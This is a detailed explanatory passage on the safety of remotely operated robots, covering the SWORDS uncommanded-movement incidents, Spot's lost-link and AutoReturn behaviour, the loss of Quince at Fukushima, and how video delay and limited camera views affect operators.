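In the early 2000s, the US Army and the manufacturer Foster-Miller built SWORDS by mounting a remotely controlled machine gun on a Talon, a tracked robot that soldiers already used against roadside bombs. A soldier drove SWORDS and aimed the gun from a control terminal.

Officials described the armed robot much as police now describe Spot. In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that officials gave assurances it was not an autonomous killer robot. It fired only when its operator pressed a button after identifying a target on video.

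Even so, the robot moved without a command at least three times during development. Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for Foster-Miller, gave the causes in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. A loose wire caused one incident and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. According to a company press release quoted in 2008 by the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, that motor had instead shut down to prevent overheating.

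Foster-Miller fixed the electrical faults with double soldering and redundant circuits, so that one broken connection could no longer cause the same problem. The company said all three incidents happened during testing in the United States, before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006.

According to Strange Horizons, which drew on interviews by the Wired journalist Noah Schachtman, the robot also sometimes ignored commands or carried them out as much as eight seconds late because of problems with the radio link. In that time, someone else could move into the spot where a soldier had ordered the robot to point its gun. Engineers changed the robot so that it would act on a command only if the command arrived right away. The expiry time on a Spot command works on the same principle.

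The Army tested SWORDS for 1,111 operating hours at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Purdy (2008), in *Ground Robotics Test and Evaluation*, a presentation by the Pentagon official in charge of ground robotics, lists the changes made for safety:

- Firing took more steps than before.
- After any break in communications, the operator had to repeat the whole arming and firing sequence.
- The gun could not fire while the operator was driving the robot.
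- Operators could use the robot only within their line of sight.
- The vehicle gained a kill switch.

Purdy acknowledged that most of these changes made the robot slightly worse at its job. The line-of-sight rule, for example, let operators see an unexpected movement for themselves, but it also kept them closer to the fighting, which the robot was meant to keep them away from.

Three SWORDS robots went to Iraq in 2007 but never patrolled. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an article for National Defense magazine, that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about safety and had the robots placed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, complained that the Army might as well have put the gun on a tripod.

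### The legend of the rebellion in Iraq

The robots became famous in April 2008, when Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the gun had started to move when it wasn't supposed to. He said it had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it".

Within days, a story spread that the robots had turned on American soldiers in Iraq. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* told it as a joke, with "traitorous would-be droid assassins" and an imagined battle to subdue them. Other outlets reported that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq.

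The story is wrong in almost every respect. Fahey did not say that the movement had happened in Iraq, and Foster-Miller denied that any such incident had occurred there. Fahey confirmed in an email that the robots were still in the country when the story appeared. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, quotes an Army statement that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. None of the known causes, which include a loose wire, involves a robot choosing a target.

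Foster-Miller's account also calls for some caution, because the company had robots to sell and called the whole thing "an urban legend" while admitting to three uncommanded movements. Fahey spoke of the gun moving, but Magnuson, writing nearly a decade after the deployment in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, said the chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. That timing is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that every incident came before the 2006 certification. There may have been a fourth movement, or someone may have misremembered.

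The Army never fully explained why it sidelined the robots. It said only that "some technical issues still remain" and that the programme had no funding. The uncommanded movements were clearly part of the reason, but how large a part is unknown.

### Why obedience is not enough

A robot without decision-making software can still move without a command, because such software is only one of the things that can move it. Gizmodo's writer was relieved that SWORDS had no AI built in, but the robot had already moved without a command.

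Better encryption or a stricter lease would have made no difference to any of the three incidents, because logins, leases and expiry times all check messages before the robot acts on them. A broken solder joint between the controller and the motor comes after those checks. If it sends current to the wrong place, the motor can turn without any message for the software to reject. On the hill, gravity moved the robot when a motor stopped working.

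Preventing this kind of movement requires other methods: duplicate circuits, brakes that hold when the power fails, sensors that compare a motor's actual movement with the controller's command, and a stop that works even if the main controller doesn't. These ordinary engineering measures are as necessary on a remotely operated robot as on an autonomous one.

They also need a lot of testing, because the faults are rare. Suppose SWORDS had run for all of its 1,111 test hours without an uncommanded movement. If such faults occur at a constant average rate, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below 3 divided by the number of hours, with 95% confidence. That is at most one fault every 370 hours. A bomb squad that ran its robot for 100 hours a year could still see one every three or four years.

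## What the robot does when the link fails

A robot that moves only on command still needs a rule for what to do when no commands arrive. Someone has to write that rule in advance, without knowing where the robot will be when it loses its signal. The second premise of safety by command, that the robot becomes safe if its link fails, therefore depends on how well that person predicted the robot's surroundings.

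Most links fail for ordinary reasons, such as a thick wall, a flat tablet battery or a snagged cable. Someone may also interfere with a link deliberately, so the rule for what the robot does next has to be acceptable even if an adversary chooses when the link fails.

### The possible responses

A tracked robot on a level floor can simply brake, but the designers of a legged robot have to choose whether it holds its position under power, sits down, or walks back the way it came.

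| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Simple and predictable | The robot may block a route, or stop where nobody can reach it |
| Hold position under power | A legged robot keeps its balance | The battery runs down, and the motors can still move |
| Sit and cut power | People can approach more safely | The robot may fall if it is on a slope or staircase |
| Retrace the route | The robot may regain its signal | It walks with nobody watching |
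| Return to the launch point (drones) | The owner gets the aircraft back | It flies with nobody in control |
| Land immediately (drones) | The unsupervised flight is short | It may come down on a road or a person |

Drones respond differently to a lost link because cutting the power in mid-air would make them fall. The American manufacturer Skydio lets owners of its Skydio 2 and 2+ drones choose the response beforehand. A returning drone climbs to a set height, 32 feet by default, and then flies home. Owners can also switch off the automatic return. Obstacle avoidance keeps working without a signal, and Skydio advises operators to "remain calm and let Skydio navigate home by itself".

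That advice is reasonable over an open field, but a drone inside a house has no room to climb 32 feet, so a police team that flies indoors needs a different setting.

### Spot's standard response

Spot sits down after 3 seconds without contact from its controller and turns off its motors after 8. Boston Dynamics gives these figures in an early edition of its *Spot User Guide* and in its *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023), which covers software version 3.3 and above. Version 5.1 came out in January 2026 (The Robot Report, *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam*, 2026), so a department should check the timings on its own robot.

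In ordinary driving, Spot has usually stopped walking well before the 3 seconds end, because the last thumbstick command has expired. A command to walk to a particular position can last longer. In those 3 seconds, the robot could cover 4.8 metres at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, or 2.7 metres at the default setting of 0.9 metres per second.

Sitting down and cutting power when the link fails is a good rule on an empty, level floor, but it was dangerous on stairs. In its early guide to Spot, Boston Dynamics warned that the robot might slide or fall when it tried to sit on a staircase, and that it could kill someone below if it fell.

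Since version 3.1 of the software, a robot that loses its link on a staircase may walk off the stairs before sitting, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*. It generally goes down, unless it has already reached the top landing.

Walking off the stairs is probably safer than falling, but it creates a hazard for anyone else on them. The robot may go up or down by itself, overriding other movement commands, and an officer following it upstairs would be in its way if it came down. Boston Dynamics therefore tells people not to stand on a staircase where Spot is active, or within two metres of the bottom.

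This descent is also uncommanded motion, which counts against the first premise. Whoever left the feature on approved a general rule in advance, which a defender of remote operation could count as approving the movement, but that person did not know an officer would be on the stairs. Developers can switch the feature off, but then the robot may try to sit on the steps.

### Other places where stopping is dangerous

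A robot that sits down in a doorway can obstruct people trying to escape. Spot is 50 centimetres wide, so it would leave a gap of 30 centimetres in an 80-centimetre doorway. It is about 19 centimetres high when sitting, so most people could step over it, but someone running through smoke or carrying a stretcher might trip. Moving the robot also takes time, because Boston Dynamics tells people to press a lockout button first and to have two people lift it.

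Stopping a robot safely beside a bomb is harder. A technician may have Spot's gripper a few centimetres above a package when the video freezes. When the robot sits, its body drops about 40 centimetres, and an outstretched arm could drop with it. Cutting the power might not help. Boston Dynamics warns that the arm may then move by up to its full length in any direction.

Holding position would be better there, at least until the battery ran low. Walking away could be as bad as sitting if the gripper was holding part of the device. Spot's obstacle avoidance doesn't protect the arm, so a robot that walked off with its arm extended could knock something over.

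The best response can therefore change during a mission. Retracing the route may be sensible in an empty corridor but reckless a minute later, when the robot is at the package. The operator has to change the setting while the link still works, and can easily forget to when concentrating on the package.

### Timers that trigger a response

Spot's newer check-in timers use what Boston Dynamics calls keep-alive policies. A policy consists of a timer and one or more actions, each with its own delay. Every check-in resets the timer to zero. If the check-ins stop, each action starts when its delay has passed.

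Boston Dynamics gives an example with four actions:

- After 10 seconds, the robot records the event.
- After 15 seconds, it starts walking back along its route.
- After 25 seconds, it shuts off its motors.
- After 60 seconds, it turns itself off completely.

Under this policy, Spot has ten seconds to walk back. At 0.9 metres per second it would cover 9 metres, which might bring it round a corner into radio range but would not get it out of a large building.

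Several programs can each have policies on the same robot, with separate timers. Suppose a tablet steers Spot while another program collects gas readings. If the gas program crashes, its policy could shut off the motors even though the operator's link still works. That might be right for a program that monitors for explosive gas, but it would be a nuisance for one that only stores data.

A developer can also tie a policy to a lease. The software deletes the policy when it issues a newer lease, so the new driver's program needs its own.

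A longer delay before a robot halts avoids unnecessary stops, but it also gives a robot that has lost its operator more time to move. Before version 3.1, Spot sat down and powered off whenever the program that owned it failed to renew its lease. Boston Dynamics acknowledged that this was "frustrating" when a short break in communication triggered it, so a lease now goes stale instead.

### AutoReturn

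Spot's AutoReturn feature makes the robot walk back along its recent path to try to regain its signal. An operator has to switch it on, and it works only for that operator, so a colleague who takes over must enable it again, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*.

The company warns that Spot "may make things worse by trying to autonomously navigate", and that the robot will probably be walking unsupervised, since AutoReturn starts when communication is poor or absent. If Spot gets trapped, it may keep trying to return until its battery runs low. If something has blocked its earlier path, it may end up in a worse place than where it started. If it completes the walk without hearing from a user, it carries out its normal response to a lost link.

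If a robot loses its link on the way out of a building, retracing its path takes it back inside. It may reach the last place where it had a signal, but that place could be further from the exit.

The main setting, maximum displacement, limits how far Spot may get from the point where AutoReturn began. This is a straight-line distance, so Spot may walk farther than the limit. Boston Dynamics says turns may add "a number of meters", but a winding path can add much more.

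Suppose Spot has searched a storeroom by walking up and down three parallel aisles. Each aisle is 9 metres long, and the aisles are 2 metres apart. The link fails at the end of the last aisle, with the limit set to 10 metres. The robot then retraces its hairpin path:

| Stretch | Total walked | Straight-line distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| Along the first aisle | 9 m | 9.0 m |
| Across to the second | 11 m | 9.2 m |
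| Back along the second | 20 m | 2.0 m |
| Across to the third | 22 m | 4.0 m |
| Along the third | 31 m | 9.8 m |

Spot has walked 31 metres without reaching its 10-metre limit. It could walk even further by making more turns inside the same circle. An officer who saw "10 m" on the tablet and stood 15 metres along the route could meet the robot on its way back.

The software emergency stop provides a second limit. AutoReturn does not override it, so Spot sits down and powers off, even mid-return, if the stop's check-ins lapse for too long. Boston Dynamics recommends setting both the displacement and this time limit as low as possible. The 31-metre walk would take about 34 seconds at 0.9 metres per second, so a team that wanted the robot to complete it would have to accept at least that much unsupervised movement.

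AutoReturn makes the most sense where people can't go and nobody is in the way, such as in a contaminated building. Quince is one of the best-known robots to go missing in such a building.

### The loss of Quince

Quince was a Japanese rescue robot that got stranded inside the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in October 2011, seven months after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant. It weighed about 26 kilograms and ran on tracks, with four flippers for climbing stairs. The Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and the International Rescue System Institute developed it for disaster sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

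The developers delivered Quince to the plant's operator, TEPCO, in June 2011. They had added a radiation meter, extra cameras and a communication cable, which was needed because radio signals could not reach the robot inside the reactor buildings. On an earlier trip into the unit 2 building, Quince had tried to install a gauge for the contaminated water in the basement, but it got stuck on a staircase landing and could not go down, according to a TEPCO spokesman quoted in the Deccan Herald.

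On 20 October, operators sent Quince into unit 2 again, on its sixth mission in the reactor buildings. It climbed to the top floor, taking photographs and measuring radiation. On the way back, its cable snagged and failed, leaving the robot on the third floor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it had measured 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor and 40 on the third.

The accounts differ on what happened first. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* (2011), the robot got stuck and later lost communication. Three months afterwards, Kon wrote in the same newspaper's *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that it suddenly shut down and lost all communication. The cable may have caught on something, held the robot in place and then broken, a sequence that fits most of the evidence.

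If the cable had pinned Quince before failing, no lost-link rule would have brought it back. If the robot could still move after the cable failed, software that had recorded the whole route might have driven it out, but a rule that only reversed its latest movements would have sent it back upstairs.

Workers at first expected to fetch Quince by hand if experts couldn't restart it, but by January 2012 they had abandoned it because of the radiation. At 40 millisieverts per hour, half an hour beside the robot would have given a worker 20 millisieverts, two-fifths of the 50 that Japan normally allows a radiation worker in a year. Quince, which had cost US$6 million, was still missing 17 months after its last mission, according to The Star (2013).

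Quince stopped moving and hurt nobody, so in a narrow sense it reached a safe state. But its operators lost a machine that kept people out of the radiation, as well as information. "We weren't able to find out enough about the site," Eiji Koyanagi of the Chiba Institute of Technology told Kon.

The developers sent in two replacements, Quince 2 and Quince 3, in February 2012, according to *Japan's Robots*. Both had a device that wound the cable in automatically. Their operators could watch the winder through a camera and see on screen how much cable was out.

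Although a radio outside the building could not reach the new robots, the developers also gave them radios so that if one shut down, the other could drive close enough to restart it. By July 2012, Quince robots had also surveyed a room in unit 1. That is encouraging, but a few successful missions are too few to establish how often the new winder would fail.

### Cable or radio

Quince shows the main weakness of a cable, but its operators had good reason to use one, because a cable works behind thick concrete and can carry power as well as data. *Cable Reel Mechanism for Mobile Robot* (2022) notes that most robots in nuclear power stations use a cable, despite the risk of snagging or tangling.

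If a robot drags a cable behind it, friction multiplies the pull it needs by e^(μθ) at each bend, where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. With a coefficient of 0.3, a right-angled corner multiplies the pull by about 1.6. Six such corners increase a pull of 5 newtons to about 85 newtons, roughly a third of Quince's weight.

A reel on the robot avoids most of this drag, because the cable can lie still on the floor while the robot moves. The return trip is harder, since the reel has to take in the slack before the robot drives over it. Cables are especially awkward for legged robots. Boston Dynamics warned in its early guide that Spot cannot detect when cords have tangled its legs, and may trip.

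A robot may get stuck even when its cable works. In February 2017, TEPCO sent a tethered robot into the containment vessel of reactor 2, where an earlier survey had estimated radiation at 650 sieverts per hour. The Japan Times (2017) reported that obstacles stopped the robot after several hours and that TEPCO eventually cut its control cable.

Radio leaves the robot free to move, but coverage can disappear when the robot turns a corner. Boston Dynamics' Spot can also lose contact temporarily when it switches from the cable at its charging dock to Wi-Fi, or from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. After supplying more than 1,000 robots, the company called connection problems "a major barrier to customer success". Its newer system, Auto-Connect, switches the robot to the best available network without breaking the connection.

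Auto-Connect should help at a factory with good Wi-Fi and mobile coverage, but not in a basement that has neither. The early Spot guide lists "unknown or poor communications performance" among the conditions to avoid, along with sporting events where crowds and their devices may interfere with control. But bomb squads often have to enter buildings where they have never tested radio coverage, and some take Spot to large public events.

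Relays can extend a radio link into such places. A team puts small radios along the route, or sends in a second robot carrying one, and each radio passes messages to the next. If the link depends on five relays in a row, and each independently works 99% of the time, the link works about 95% of the time. A mesh network is less likely to fail because messages can take more than one path, but it needs more radios.

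For a short approach to a suspicious package, a radio link with a cable in reserve is probably best. Deep inside a reactor building, a cable with an automatic winder is more dependable, and a second robot nearby with a radio is a sensible backup. The reserve link has to be ready before the robot goes in, because nobody can walk into a place like unit 2 to connect another if the first one fails.

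## What the operator can see, and the cost of delay

The third premise of safety by command is that the operator knows enough to command well. Even when the link works, the operator still has to understand the pictures it carries. The operator needs to know where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it is about to do, which engineers call situation awareness.

### What a camera leaves out

Someone standing in a corridor can see nearly everything ahead and to both sides, but a camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip only about 1.15 metres wide at a distance of one metre. An operator relying on that camera alone would not see a person standing next to the robot's back legs.

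A single camera also makes distance and size hard to tell apart. An 80-centimetre doorway two metres away looks as wide on screen as a 1.2-metre doorway three metres away, so an operator who misjudges the distance will misjudge the doorway's width too.

Because the camera tilts with the robot, a sloping floor can look level on the screen, and an operator sitting outside can't feel the slope. The operator also can't feel whether a door handle is locked or just stiff, and the camera shows a gripper on a handle in both cases. Some robots have a microphone, which might pick up a voice or the hiss of escaping gas, but others don't.

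Most of these gaps caused trouble at the World Trade Center in September 2001, the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004), an account by a leader of one of the robot teams, lists the lack of depth perception as one of the biggest difficulties. Operators also could not see to the sides, and the robots often drove over something or got trapped against an obstacle just outside the camera's view. One model could project a laser grid onto the scene to help operators judge distance, but the grid was hard to interpret. The two smaller models, each the size of a shoebox, had no tilt sensor, although neither could right itself if it flipped over.

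The robots also sank into loose paper, which covered the camera for an average of 18% of each run, according to a colleague's analysis of the video. An average run lasted 6 minutes and 44 seconds, so the camera was typically covered for more than a minute. Experienced operators spent time adjusting the headlights even though they knew the camera corrected for brightness automatically. They said they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

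In the most troubling example, the robot's camera recorded three sets of human remains in a hollow steel beam. Many rescue workers watched the video repeatedly at the site but identified only one set. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later.

Nobody had to steer while watching a replay, so the effort of driving can't explain the mistake. Murphy blames the limits of unaided human perception, which fatigue made worse. The case also supports recording the video, because a second group could check what the first had seen. New York's police keep no video from their robots, so they could not check footage this way after a call.

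Eleven years later, Murphy's research centre, CRASAR, judged in *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* (2012) that the robots used in the response had been "physically good enough" and that the way people and robots worked together most needed improvement. It pointed readers to Jennifer Casper's study of the response, one of the most cited papers in the field.

### Working out where the robot is

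*Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might notice a dark line across the floor, recognise it as the top of a staircase, and realise that the robot will reach it in two seconds. If the operator fails to do any of these, the robot could fall down the stairs.

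In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) studied five robot operators during a disaster-response exercise. The journal version, by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, reported that the operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a search robot's job is to look around. The operators also struggled to fit the robot's view into their understanding of the whole site, which is a clearer sign of trouble. They made up for it by asking team members who were there.

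Five people are too few for a reliable estimate of how much time operators lose this way. Burke and colleagues report another study, with 28 operators, in which those who talked more with their teammates about the task had better awareness ratings and found the victim more often. Talking may have helped them, but operators who already understood the scene may also have had more to say.

### How delay adds up

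By the time a picture reaches the operator's screen, a moving robot has left the place it shows. The robot's computer first compresses the image (video encoding). The link then carries it to the tablet, which decodes and displays it. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves a thumb. The command then travels back, and the robot's software processes it before the motors respond.

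A robot might be walking at 1.6 metres per second when someone steps into its path. The delays below are illustrative:

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the screen | 0.2 s | 0.32 m |
| Operator reacts | 0.7 s | 1.12 m |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.1 s | 0.16 m |
| Total before braking begins | 1.0 s | 1.60 m |

Braking would add the same 0.64 metres as before, for a total of 2.24 metres, which is more than the two-metre clearance around Spot. If the person were walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the gap between them would shrink by 3 metres before braking even began.

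In this example, most of the distance comes from the operator's reaction time. Halving both transmission delays would save 24 centimetres, while halving the speed would save 80 centimetres and also shorten the braking distance. The reaction time would be longer than 0.7 seconds if the operator were looking at the wrong part of the screen, as may happen while reading a gas meter.

Real delays depend heavily on the network. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested a remotely operated robot that works inside blood vessels. Across the networks tested, the median one-way delay ranged from 8 to 392 milliseconds for commands and from 13 to 523 milliseconds for video. Operators completed all but one attempt, which failed because the robot malfunctioned. But median completion times differed by 14 seconds between two conditions with similar median delays, so the median delay is not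 enough to predict how well someone will work.

A quoted delay may also leave out the slowest part. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) reports a median round trip of 9 milliseconds for a command and its acknowledgement. The study did not measure how long an event in front of the camera took to appear on the display, and the paper warns against treating the 9 milliseconds as that delay. A police department can measure it by pointing the robot's camera at a running stopwatch and photographing the stopwatch and the operator's display together.

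*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends measuring the delay from the command to the robot's actual movement, because the software's calculation time can be very different from the time the robot takes to respond.

### Moving and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple handling task took when they added a delay to the link. They found that, in some circumstances, they could predict this time from how people performed without the delay.

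Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a short movement, stopped until they could see the result, and made the next one. Each wait lasts at least as long as the delay. If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and check eight times, a one-second delay makes it take at least 28 seconds.

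Move-and-wait suits a bomb squad working on a stationary package. It is much less useful around people, because a suspect can cross a room during one wait. It also fails when the robot itself moves during the wait, for example when it starts to slide down a slope.

Operators who don't wait for the delayed video tend to overshoot. They keep pushing the stick because the picture still shows the robot short of its target, and then have to reverse when the picture catches up.

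### Measuring the cost

MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, measured the effect of much shorter delays. Eight people used a mouse to move a cursor onto targets of different sizes, with four amounts of lag:

| Lag | Average time per movement | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 0.91 s | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 0.93 s | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1.06 s | 4.9% |
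| 225 ms | 1.49 s | 11.3% |

At the longest lag, people took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors, so they were not trading accuracy for speed.

Lag also did more damage when the target was small or far away. MacKenzie and Ware fitted their results with this formula, in milliseconds:

time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty

The difficulty, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of (distance ÷ target width + 1). Moving the cursor 15 centimetres to a target 5 centimetres wide has a difficulty of 2 bits, so a lag of 200 milliseconds adds 0.4 seconds. If the target is 1 centimetre wide, the difficulty is 4 bits and the same lag adds 0.8 seconds. A smaller target needs more corrections, and the person has to wait for the picture to update after each one.

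A mouse is much easier to control than a robot, and its user can see the whole scene. The experiment is therefore evidence that precise work suffers most from delay, but weaker evidence of how much delay would affect a bomb technician.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, used a task closer to real driving. Ten people steered a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while the researchers delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Speed and accuracy both showed their first significant drop between neighbouring steps from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that suggests they were working harder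 before their driving got noticeably worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, partly because they found no significant difference between 400 and 500. That limit looks too high for work near people, because accuracy had already fallen at 300. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could also have missed a real difference between the two longest delays. It measured how far the robot strayed from its path but didn't count collisions, so we can't tell from it how many more a given delay would cause.

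*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested delay on real equipment. When people aimed at a target 2 centimetres across, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay lengthened the average completion time. Once the total delay fell below about 100 milliseconds, further cuts brought little improvement. Together, these experiments suggest that a team should try to keep the delay below about 100 milliseconds for fine work and slow down well before it reaches 300 milliseconds.

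### When the operator can feel the robot's grip

Some remote arms give the operator a sense of touch, which a camera can't provide. Sensors measure the force on the gripper, and motors push back on the operator's hand, as on Goertz's electric arms from the 1950s. If the signal is delayed, however, this feedback can make the arm shake.

When the gripper presses into a springy surface, the operator feels this force:

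F(t) = k × x(t − T)

Here k is the stiffness of the surface, x is how far the gripper has pressed in, and T is the delay between the movement and the force the operator feels. The force felt at any moment therefore matches the gripper's position T seconds earlier.

When force feedback is delayed, an operator pushing the robot against a surface feels too little resistance at first and pushes too far. As the operator pulls back, the motors in the hand controller still apply the strong force from a moment earlier, which throws the hand back too far. The late force returns more energy than the operator put in, so each swing can be bigger than the last unless friction or a firm grip absorbs the extra energy. Waiting for the feedback to catch up is harder than with delayed video, because the motors push the operator's hand whether or not the operator wants to move.

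Passivity-based control prevents this by ensuring that the link never gives out more energy than it has taken in. In one common method, each side sends the other a single signal, called a wave variable, that combines its speed and force. *Development of a force reflecting manual controller prototype for teleoperation* (2021) models each wave as arriving T seconds later but otherwise unchanged, so the link can store energy for that time but can't create any. If the delay varies, engineers can add a gain that adjusts the strength of the waves.

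The drawback is a less accurate sense of touch. With one plausible setting and a one-way delay of 0.1 seconds, a rigid wall would feel like a spring that gives 2 centimetres under a push of 4 newtons, about the weight of a full drinks can. An arm moving freely would feel 2 kilograms heavier. Doubling the delay would double both figures, to 4 centimetres and 4 kilograms.

This softness hides the detail a technician needs to test whether a wire is tight. Force feedback can be very useful over a short cable, but over a slow or unreliable radio link, the technician may learn more from a good close-up camera and a force reading on the screen.

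### Better views and predicted movement

More sensors don't necessarily give the operator a better understanding of the situation. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) noted that operators generally had poor situation awareness even in experiments with better-equipped robots and more experienced drivers. They thought conventional interfaces were a likely reason. When the video and map are in separate windows, for example, the operator has to combine them mentally while driving.

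Reducing delay has the clearest measured benefit of the available remedies, at least until the delay falls to about 100 milliseconds. But the whole chain has to get faster, because speeding up only one part of the robot brings limited improvement, according to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*.

A wider camera view would help the operator see obstacles beside the robot, but it spreads the same number of pixels over more of the scene. If a picture is 1,920 pixels across and covers 60 degrees, a wire 2 millimetres thick and one metre away is nearly 4 pixels wide. With a 180-degree view, the wire is little more than 1 pixel wide and could easily disappear when the robot compresses the video. A bomb squad therefore needs a wide view for driving and a narrow one for inspecting the package.

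Virtual reality can give the operator a sense of depth and a natural way to look around. Ware and Balakrishnan found in *Reaching for objects in VR displays* that lag in tracking the user's head made relatively little difference to how well people reached for virtual objects, but lag in tracking the hand was critical, especially for small targets. A headset would not remove the delay in commands to a robot's arm, however good the picture was. Lag in a headset can also make people feel sick.

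In the 2026 telepresence experiment, participants used an immersive display and a treadmill to guide a robot through a maze with foam walls. A spotter looked after the person on the treadmill, while a second experimenter watched the robot and stepped in when contact with a wall might damage it. Police officers would use robots in places without foam walls, and an officer wearing a headset might not notice danger nearby.

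A predictive display deals with delay by drawing the robot where it should be now, instead of where the latest picture shows it. The mouse experiment gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. Removing the longest lag entirely would have saved 0.58 seconds per movement and prevented about two-thirds of the errors. A real display would do worse, because its prediction would be wrong whenever the robot slipped, and it couldn't predict events such as somebody opening a door.

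Haptic cues are simpler than force feedback. The controller might vibrate when the gripper touches something, but it doesn't push the operator's hand, so the cue can't start the kind of shaking that delayed forces cause. The vibration still arrives late, so if the gripper is moving at 5 centimetres per second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, the gripper may have pushed 1.5 centimetres further before the operator feels the cue. Near a bomb, the operator would have to move the arm much more slowly for the warning to be useful.

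Software can also mark objects on the screen, although the operator then depends on what it selects. A department comparing any of these products should ask for results from the same task with and without the feature. The results should include collisions as well as completion times, because an operator who feels more confident may simply drive faster.

### Crew size and training

A second person can look at things the driver has no time for. In 2013, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues tested this with a simulator for a robot that finds chemical, radiological and other hazards (*The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle*). Eight students worked alone and 16 worked in pairs, where one drove while the other read the sensors and gave directions. They searched a tunnel for a gas leak and a school for three radiation sources.

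The pairs finished both searches faster. In the school, which had more obstacles, people working alone switched their gaze between the two screens about twice as often as the two members of a pair did combined. But collisions and mistakes did not differ significantly. Matheson and colleagues suggest that the pairs may have used the extra help to work faster rather than more accurately. With only eight crews of each kind, the study could also have missed a modest safety benefit.

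None of the students had used the system before, and each had only 15 minutes of training. Matheson and colleagues think extra training might overcome the disadvantage of working alone. That would matter to a small police department, which may find it easier to train one operator well than to keep two on call.

Some jobs need a second person. At the World Trade Center, one person drove while another handled the robot's cable or safety rope. The handler pulled the cable about eight times per run to stop it tangling and used it about nine times to help the robot climb or go deeper. Those pulls also moved the robot, so the driver had to know about them to understand what the camera showed.

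A second person helps most when they have a defined job. At a bomb call, the driver could watch the gripper while a colleague follows the robot's position on a floor plan and calls out people, stairs and the distance to the package. Either should be able to say "stop" without first explaining why.

Learning to drive a robot is quicker than learning to understand a scene through it. Montecalvo's estimate of one or two days of training may hold for walking Spot and climbing stairs, but it is little evidence that an operator can then judge a gap or recognise a device in poor light. At the World Trade Center, rescue teams preferred operators with search-and-rescue experience, and operators with no field experience did not go onto the rubble.

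Skills also fade when nobody uses them. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems, a trade magazine, that a robot bought for rare disasters may sit unused for years, leaving nobody trained to operate it when it is needed. This happened in a couple of nuclear disasters. The technology also changes quickly, so an operator who learned on an old controller may need to learn a new one from scratch.

Regular exercises should therefore include the conditions that make remote work difficult. An instructor can add half a second of delay, cover one camera, or put the robot in a room the operator has never seen. Halfway through, the instructor can stop the robot and ask the operator to mark its position on a floor plan, say what is behind it, and predict where the next command will take it. Wrong answers show the instructor what the operator needs to practise.

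## Breakdowns and operator mistakes in the field

A robot can fail to do its job even when a trained operator has a clear picture. Smit's remark that Spot doesn't think for itself is not evidence that the robot is less likely to fail, although a machine with fewer decisions to make may seem to have fewer ways to go wrong.

A robot is predictable if the same command always produces the same response, and reliable if it does its job without failing. A tracked robot with a worn track might pull to the left whenever it drives forward. Its operator soon learns to steer against the pull, so the robot is predictable, but it may still shed the track halfway down a corridor. Spot is closer to the opposite case on a staircase, because its operator can't say exactly where the left rear foot will land, but the robot may reach the top nearly every time.

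Leaving fewer decisions to software mainly makes a robot more predictable, because its response to a command depends on fewer things. It does not help with a weak motor or a flat battery, and it gives more of the work to a person, who may press the wrong button. The robot Quince, for example, went where its operators drove it, but they lost it when its cable failed.

A robot's reliability matters for safety because a bomb technician can stay at a distance only while the robot works. If it breaks down beside a suspicious package, someone may have to put on a protective suit and walk up to the package.

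### Early failure records

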